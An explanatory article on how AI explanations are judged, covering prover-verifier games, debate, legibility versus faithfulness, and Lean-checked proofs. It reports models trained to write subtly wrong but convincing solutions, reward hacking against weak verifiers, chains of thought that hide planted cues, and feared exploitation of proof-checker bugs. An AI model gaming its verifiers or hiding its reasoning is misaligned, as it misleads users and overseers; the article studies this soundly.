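# Choosing the audience an AI's explanations must satisfy

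## What it means for an explanation to satisfy an audience

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Several alignment methods require a language model, a program that generates text, to explain its answers. Under these methods, an explanation is good if another person or system can follow it, check it or use it to get the same result. The explainer is the system that produces the explanation, and the audience is the person, model or program whose reaction determines whether the explanation is good. Developers often train the explainer on those reactions, so training favours whatever the audience rewards, even when the audience is wrong.

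OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a wrong solution to a school problem, written by a model that the company had rewarded for misleading a smaller one. In the problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. The solution restates these facts in order, multiplies 3 by 5 to give Shawna an age of 15, then multiplies 15 by 5 and concludes that the father is 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the solution turns the words into the wrong numbers, since Shawna's age should be 3 times 3.

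A small model might well accept this solution, because it looks like a correct one and the arithmetic holds. The explainer had learned to write such solutions by earning high scores from a small model. A copy of the explainer would probably work out 45 for itself on a problem this easy and reject 75, but it will tend to misread the problems that the explainer tends to misread. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models often favour solutions resembling their own reasoning. A hurried layperson may accept the solution after checking that the two multiplications are right.

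A mathematician would compare each line with the question and stop at the first calculation. Mathematicians also reject work whose final answer matches the answer key. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), reasoning models gave the correct final answer to 80.1% of hard problems, but human experts judged only 39.7% of the reasoning to be sound. Audiences can disagree even when they use the same marking scheme. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), human graders gave students' work exactly the same mark 82% of the time, while no model matched the expert mark more than 38% of the time.

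### Where audiences come in

Most of the methods use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The audience often reads the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its final answer.

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be correct. The two train in turns, so that the verifier learns from the prover's latest attempts and the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In debate, two models, or two copies of one model, argue against each other before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The debater that convinces the judge earns the reward, which is meant to encourage each side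 to expose the other's errors.

Legibility training rewards reasoning that another reader, usually a weaker model, can follow or use to reach the right answer. Usually no opponent points out flaws in the reasoning. In monitoring, a person or a second model (the monitor) reads a model's chain of thought for signs that it is about to do something harmful. Developers don't have to use the monitor's verdict in training, but if they reward reasoning that passes, the monitor becomes another audience the model must satisfy.

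The audience in these experiments is often a model standing in for the people who will rely on the answer. People are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of judgments. On the hardest tasks, people may also be weaker than the explainer. For this reason, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge weaker than the model in training, to imitate a future in which an older model oversees a newer one. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind OpenAI's example, adds that using a model as the audience lets researchers vary how much weaker it is than the explainer and observe the effect.

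A stand-in can also lack the expertise to judge an explanation. On research-level mathematics, two of the model judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) each gave more than half of the wrong solutions a higher score than the judge's own average for the question. Even a stand-in that judges well may have different blind spots from the people it replaces.

### Completeness and soundness

The vocabulary for an audience's failures comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Completeness means that the audience accepts correct explanations from an honest explainer. Soundness means that it rejects wrong explanations, even those built to convince it.

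Kirchner and colleagues put this formally. Write c(x, z) = 1 if z is a correct solution to problem x, and v(x, z) = 1 if the verifier accepts it. For a prover π:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same family as π and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Checkability consists of two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness is a condition on one explainer, which must also get every problem right, while soundness covers every explainer of the same kind, including those trained to mislead. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since an audience that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

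No real audience meets the exact conditions, so Kirchner and colleagues relax them. The prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions but seldom accept wrong solutions that an adversary finds with a limited amount of optimization. The limit matters because an audience that rejects those wrong solutions may still accept others found with more optimization.

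Human audiences also make errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who asks for details, checks them one at a time and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. For example, suppose the checks are independent, a false claim passes each one half the time, and a true claim fails each one 3% of the time because the person occasionally blunders. With five checks, the person accepts 3% of false claims and 86% of true ones. With ten, the person accepts only 0.1% of false claims but also only 74% of true ones. In the model, the reliability of each check depends on the person's effort and expertise and on how demanding the check is. Fatigue limits the number of checks, so the same reader can be less reliable at the end of the day than in the morning.

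### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a given audience can follow an explanation and notice its errors, so the same text can be highly legible to one reader and illegible to another. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, based on whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. A flawless proof in Chinese therefore scores 0 if the question was in English.

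Following an explanation is easier than catching its errors. Emmons and colleagues deliberately leave correctness out of their scale, so confused reasoning can earn full marks if a person can follow it. Kirchner and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the reader should understand the text well enough to spot any error in it. The solution that ends in 75 would do very well on the first standard but may fail the second when the reader is a hurried layperson.

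Whether an explanation satisfies its audience depends on who wrote it as well as who reads it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's work. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect, whereas strong models carry an early mistake through consistently. Soundness measured on one explainer is therefore a poor predictor of soundness on another.

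Correct solutions can also be hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues gave human evaluators 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI reports that the evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on less optimized solutions.

Faithfulness is a different property, which an explanation has when it reports how the explainer actually reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it may leave out minor computation. (They also use "completeness" and "soundness" for two of their criteria, in senses unrelated to the ones above.) They illustrate failures of faithfulness with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12, so the third side is 13 and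 the perimeter is 30. If someone adds the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question, a model may write out the usual steps, answer 32 and never mention the added line. A model may also write that the third side is 16 but then add 13 and get 30, which doesn't follow from the steps it wrote.

Such omissions are common. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively, although tests of this kind may overstate the problem. In another of their cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described the carrying procedure that children learn at school. Anyone can check that explanation, and it leads to the right answer, but it is a poor account of what the model did.

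Readers cannot easily make up for this by reading more closely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, by restarting the model many times from each point. In one solution, two steps looked alike, each raising the possibility of an earlier mistake, but the first had no effect while the second increased the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

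Legibility and faithfulness tend to increase together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. But a developer can also deliberately make an explanation legible without requiring it to be faithful. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) let one model solve the problem and train a second to translate the solution into a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. This is meant to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when its output must be checkable as well as correct. The translation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but monitoring for harmful intent would call for the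 original reasoning.

### What approval selects for

If the reward is the audience's approval, training selects for everything that raises approval, and correctness is only part of that. Let a be the share of solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that the audience accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. Then:

approval rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Approval can rise because more solutions are correct, because correct solutions are easier to recognize, or because wrong solutions are more convincing. The second is the purpose of legibility training. The third is exploitation, where approval rises through the audience's errors and habits with no gain in correctness. The reward is the same in each case. Exploitation can arise without any intention to deceive, if some wrong solutions happen to score well and training makes their features more common.

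In an invented example, a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. The solver then trains against that verifier until the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's accuracy stays at 60%.

| Per 100 solutions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 | 32 |
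| All accepted | 58 | 86 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are right | 93% | 63% |

Acceptance is now almost useless to a user, even though the approval rate has climbed from 58% to 86%, which would look like progress on a training chart. About 63% of accepted solutions are right, compared with 60% of all solutions. The incentive to be right has also shrunk, because correcting a wrong solution used to raise its chance of acceptance from 10% to 90% and now raises it only from 80% to 90%. The invented 80% is not extreme, since the verifier in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues rejected 17% of a strong model's errors and accepted most of the rest, though nobody had trained that model against it.

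Experiments show the same divergence. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the approval of a weaker, unchanging judge, with no opposing debater, the reward rose while the model's accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding a prover only with the verifier's score and stopped each round when the prover's accuracy dropped below 20%. Accuracy generally took longer to drop that far when the verifier was larger or had been retrained on earlier failures.

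A verifier can approve nearly all of a model's answers when almost none are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) had a small language model rewrite strings of digits while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had built in the loophole and shown the model examples of its use beforehand, so the result shows how far approval can diverge from correctness but is weak evidence of how often this happens unprompted.

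An audience's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an accepted error and repeat it. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions at random, and the model's final accuracy on a mathematics test was 72%, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate verifier. Random errors give training nothing consistent to reinforce, although they harm some models much more.

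Moya and colleagues prove that a verifier's accepted errors leave the same training record as correct answers would, so the explainer's developers cannot detect those errors by analyzing that record alone. They need some independent information about which answers are right. In the digit experiment, a training correction that used correctness labels on about a quarter of the accepted answers brought accuracy to 95.2%.

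## Deciding what the audience must be able to do with the explanation

Choosing an audience also means choosing a task for it. A reader may have to follow the explanation, check its result, use it to reproduce the result, or use it to predict how the explainer will behave in a new case. Training a model on one of these four tests can produce text that fails the others. The equation 3x + 7 = 22, whose solution is x = 5, can illustrate each test.

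A reader follows an explanation if they can state the claim in each step and identify the earlier statements it depends on. The legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues measures roughly this. A model trained on this test would learn to write short steps in familiar words and to restate each fact before using it. It would write wrong solutions in the same way, because a reader can follow "subtract 7 from 22 to get 14" and still miss the error.

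Checking means accepting the explanation if the result is right and rejecting it if the result is wrong, so it combines completeness and soundness. The reader doesn't have to know where the result came from. Putting 5 into the equation and getting 22 is enough to check the answer. A model trained on this test would learn to write whatever passes the check, including correct work that no person can read and any errors that the check misses.

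In a reproduction test, the reader gets the problem and the explanation and must reach the right result. The useful quantity is the improvement over the reader's success without help:

reproduction gain = P(reader is right, given problem and explanation) − P(reader is right, given problem alone)

If readers only have to give the correct answer after reading an explanation, "The answer is 5" earns a perfect score because they can copy the number, but they are no closer to solving a similar problem, such as 3x + 7 = 25. A model trained on this test would learn to state the answer early and plainly. The designer can prevent this by testing readers on a changed problem, or by cutting the explanation off before the answer and having them finish it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the second method, with a weaker model as the reader, to measure transfer utility.

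Researchers call the prediction test simulatability. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim describe two versions in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), had people predict a model's behaviour with and without explanations. Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, so asking readers whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

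A model trained to give explanations that help its audience predict its answers would learn to state what those answers depend on, whether the reasons are good or bad. It might also learn to behave more simply, because a model that always answers "yes" is easy to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) included some of their model's existing answers to altered questions in its training data to keep those answers stable.

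### Following a text without knowing which steps mattered

A reader can understand every line of a solution and still not know which lines led the model to its answer. Du and colleagues measured each step's effect by restarting the model from that step 50 times, and also tested how well readers can judge that effect. They used 1,800 solutions to 180 mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it lastingly changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential.

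The readers were four Qwen models, which rated the importance of each step from the text alone. The best one beat chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training the readers on examples helped mainly with wrong solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained readers ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions but only 8–16% in correct ones, where about 72% was possible.

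Part of this difference may come from an easy clue, since the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the final answer. No people took part, so a mathematician might do better, but mathematical skill may not help much. A step can be logically necessary and still have no effect on the model's chances, if the model would have supplied it after any restart. A mathematician who correctly marks that step as essential to the solution would still misjudge its effect on the model's chances.

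An explanation can be fluent and still do little to help its audience predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a predictor model various explanations of how three other models had answered reading-comprehension questions. It then predicted those models' answers to further questions. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the original answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the most influential evidence as fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most, by 18 to 24 points.

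Even that last figure overstates how much the reasoning reveals about the model that wrote it. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. So about three-quarters of the benefit probably came from information about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any model that had read it.

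### Predicting the explainer

An explanation can be reasonable and easy to follow and still give a false idea of what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, again killing the men.

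To measure how often explanations help, Mayne and colleagues had predictor models guess the explainer's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They then calculated:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors (0.06/0.20), so the gain is 30%. Across 18 models, on tasks such as judging from a patient's profile whether they have heart disease, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, so the explanations carried some information about the model that wrote them. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

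Hase and Potts trained models to do well on a test of this kind. They added a cue to each question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and rewarded reasoning from which a second model could predict what the answer would be without the cue. When the reasoning fell short, the model rewrote it to state that the cue had influenced the answer. Accuracy at detecting the cue's influence rose by 35 points. Prediction improved by only 2 points on more general alterations, such as changing "most" to "least" in a question, and did not improve for cues that argued against an answer. The models had apparently learned to report one kind of influence, which is useful to a monitor looking for it, but the training gave them no reason to stop following the cue.

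*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that when models were trained to explain their own odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. This happened because the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. A developer who tested the explanations only on a weak predictor would have seen an improvement and missed the harm to strong ones.

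### Checking without following

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof came without a paper and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

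The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts vet.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

They used several checkers because any one may have a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unasked, but still built a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker also accepted Alpöge's proof.

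A kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zeros, whereas the theorem concerns positive whole numbers. This version is refuted by 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it can exist. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

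For the Riemann proof, people have to read about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains them clause by clause. Even a text this short can contain a mistake. Mathlib's formal statement comes from the project described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and Loeffler's first version did not exclude the point 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If Lean's value at 1 had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem, and the value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

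Other statements take far more reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

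On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two rewritten editions of the Riemann proof, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition in a five-hour run. Kernels accept the original too, so their acceptance gives an explainer no reason to prefer a proof 200 times shorter. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that brevity is a poor guide to what people can follow. Both editions are still code, and a reader would need to know Lean and a great deal of number theory.

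Rubinstein has also used AI models to help draft a 265-page guide for readers who know classical number theory. The 22 November version derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. A number theorist can follow much more of the guide than of the Lean code, but could not accept the guide alone as a proof.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

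Mathematicians and philosophers have argued over computer-assisted proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and verify it. Nobody had done this for the computer's part. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment with a machine, and had changed what "proof" means.

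The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that the only reason people need to survey a proof is to check it. On this view, a reliable computer check can replace the survey without changing the meaning of "proof". The Riemann case favours Teller, since a person reading 250,000 pages would surely make more mistakes than several independent checkers. Tymoczko was still right that trust in the result depends partly on facts about machines.

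The mathematician William Thurston raised a different concern in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour theorem mostly because they wanted to understand the proof, rather than because they doubted the theorem was true. Checking the proof, however thoroughly, would not give them that understanding. Thurston saw the advance of human understanding as the purpose of mathematics.

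In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. That can be enough for an engineer who applies a theorem, but a number theorist who hopes to use the ideas behind the Riemann proof on another problem needs the understanding that Thurston wanted. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalization because it could greatly expand exploration and discovery, but they expect lasting damage if people do it badly.

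### The STOC video rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now expects authors to understand their results as well as submit proofs that reviewers can check. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the 2027 rules on the grounds that authors can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them, and would then be unable to explain the result or answer questions about it. Each submission therefore needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video is for expert reviewers and should reflect the authors' own understanding. It cannot supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers still check the paper, and the video tests whether the author, as a second audience, can follow what the AI produced.

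Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, although nobody has to watch it. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and watching every video would take roughly 550 to 830 hours. The rule also does not fully address the committee's concern about authors who cannot answer questions. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, and reviewers cannot question a recording, so an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. A short live conversation about a changed version of the problem would be harder to fake, but arranging one for each of 1,665 papers would take much more work.

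### Matching the test to the decision

Which test to use depends on what the audience will decide after reading.

| Decision | Test | What could pass without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on this result | Checking | An error that the check misses, or a correct proof of the wrong statement |
| How to extend, repair or teach the method | Reproduction | The answer, stated early |
| Whether to rely on the explainer in new cases | Prediction | Facts about the task that would help to predict any model |
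| Whether to present the result as one's own work | Following, with questions from an expert | A rehearsed script, if the questions are easy to foresee |

A designer can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down who will decide and what they will decide. A doctor who wants to know whether one diagnosis is right can check it with a further medical test. A hospital that is considering the model for next year's patients has to predict how the model will behave.
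2. Choose a test and write the cheapest text that would pass it. If that text would be useless for the decision, change the test, for example by removing the answer from the explanation before the reader sees it.
3. Measure how well the audience does without the explanation. For prediction, also try another model's explanation, to separate information about the task from information about the explainer.
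4. List what the test leaves to people and assign it to someone. With a Lean proof, a person who knows the subject must read the formal statement and any definitions that experts have not already vetted.
5. If the decision requires two abilities, test both and keep the scores separate. An average would allow a fluent talk to make up for a gap in the proof.

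## Setting how much weaker the verifier should be in prover-verifier training

Developers who want explanations that an audience can check may train the explainer in a prover-verifier game. They must then choose how much weaker the verifier should be than the prover, a difference called the capability gap. A verifier as strong as the prover may accept solutions that a hurried person could not follow, and a very weak one may be unable to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

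Kirchner and colleagues ran the main experiment with language models. Training went well when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), and badly when it had 1/10,000 or when the two models were the same size. These figures come from one family of models and one set of school mathematics problems, so they are only a starting point for a new task.

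### History: the game of 2021

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for small neural networks and yes-or-no questions. The verifier earned reward for answering correctly, and the prover earned reward whenever the verifier answered "yes", even when the correct answer was "no". Both gain from a good proof when the correct answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover gains only by misleading the verifier. Training should therefore teach the verifier a rule that false claims cannot satisfy.

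In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When there was no blue plus, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

Anil and colleagues found that the order of moves matters. They compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the problem. A verifier that knows the problem before choosing its strategy can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If both commit at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither can start a useful exchange alone.

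In the version that works, the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the verifier's strategy is the best available, given how the prover would respond to each one. Anil and colleagues proved that in their setting these verifier-first equilibria are exactly the complete and sound outcomes.

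That proof requires restrictions on the strategies, such as the prover always sending the same message for the same problem. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the result fails when these restrictions are relaxed. They recovered it for a game with several rounds of messages, in which the players' scores depend on the worst case instead of the average.

Anil and colleagues also tested whether their trained verifiers could be fooled. They froze each verifier and then either kept training the prover or searched directly for the most convincing message. On the picture task, the verifier from the game still rejected almost every false claim, while a second verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted them all.

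### The training loop for language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. Their prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, its instructions ask for a detailed solution. In the "sneaky" role, they also ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, on the pretext that this will help the user study. Training then runs as follows:

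1. Divide the problems into two halves, one for each model, so that the two never train on the same problem.
2. Collect solutions from the initial prover and sort them by whether the final answer is right. Train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score right ones above wrong ones for the same problem.
3. Fix the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random. Reward the helpful role for solutions that are right and convincing, and the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
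4. Replace some of the verifier's examples with the new prover's solutions, again half right and half wrong. Return both models to their starting state and repeat from step 2.

Only the verifier's examples change from one round to the next. OpenAI explains that once those examples include a trick that worked, the trick stops being convincing and the prover has to find another. In the first rounds, the sneaky prover wrote solutions full of obvious mistakes. By the fourth, it could write a solution to a problem about painting rooms that was sound except for one division, 1150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 instead of 2.875. The error changed the answer from three gallons of paint to four.

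The theory behind the loop gives each player a utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem x. As before, c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, but the verifier's score v can now be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½·E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½·E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals the truth. The prover's utility is

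R_P = ½·E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½·E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The reward must meet two conditions:

- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not, whatever their scores.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

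Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The main step shows that equilibrium requires soundness. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, a sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution. The verifier would then incur a penalty that a better strategy would have avoided, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

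This argument assumes that the prover can write any solution. A real language model can produce only some of the possible strategies, and it writes partly at random. Training may therefore settle while the verifier still accepts wrong solutions that this prover never finds. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

### A reward that breaks the theory's conditions

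The reward that worked best in practice violates the first condition. The prover writes a batch of solutions, and each solution's margin is its verifier score minus the batch average. If the margin is zero or negative, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution fits the prover's role. If the margin is positive, the reward equals the margin when the solution fits the role and the negative of the margin when it does not. A helpful prover therefore gets −0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average, but −1 for a correct solution that scores below average.

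Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which equaled the verifier's score for solutions that fit the role and a fixed penalty for all others. Under this reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the sneaky style without learning to recognize errors.

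To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the theory's reward, it could separate the roles easily throughout training. Under the reward that worked, it could do so in early rounds but did little better than chance in the last. A developer can run the same check with little compute on any game of this kind. If a tiny model can tell the roles apart, the verifier's high accuracy may come from style.

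### Results at different gaps

| Verifier's training compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; a weak prover with poor solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, stable training across the range |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust; the prover was accurate but poorly legible |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solutions could degenerate into nonsense. For example, when asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover wrote at length about introducing "useful notations" and answered 385 dollars.

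Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the size gap itself causes the problems at both extremes. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check a solution at all. If the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, and new examples do not make the verifier robust. But they also warn that unsuitable settings may be the cause, since they tuned the mixture of old and new examples for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused it for the other sizes. The experiments also do not show where between 1/60 and equal size training starts to fail.

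Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded against the 1/100 verifier within 8,000 training steps, while two of the three kept succeeding against the 1/1,000 verifier until the fifth round. Robustness alone would therefore favour larger verifiers within this range.

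A verifier can also become stronger by using more compute when it checks, which a ratio of training compute does not capture. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built the prover and the verifier from the same model and still trained it to write much better proofs. They first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. Later, it labelled new proofs by examining each one many times, with further checks on whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof received full marks only if no examination found a real flaw. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

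Repeating a weak check can make it strong. If a single examination has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent examinations have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But repetition won't help find a flaw that the verifier can never detect, and examinations by one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so the gain in correctness is real. But Shao and colleagues did not train against a sneaky prover or test whether people found the proofs easier to check. Their result shows that a verifier of equal size can help make a prover accurate, but not whether it can avoid the failures in robustness and legibility that Kirchner and colleagues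 saw at equal size.

### The test on hurried people

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions from several stages of training. They had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to judge the whole solution as well as its final answer. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in random order, and never learned whether their judgments were correct. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues removed four contractors who did no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgments.

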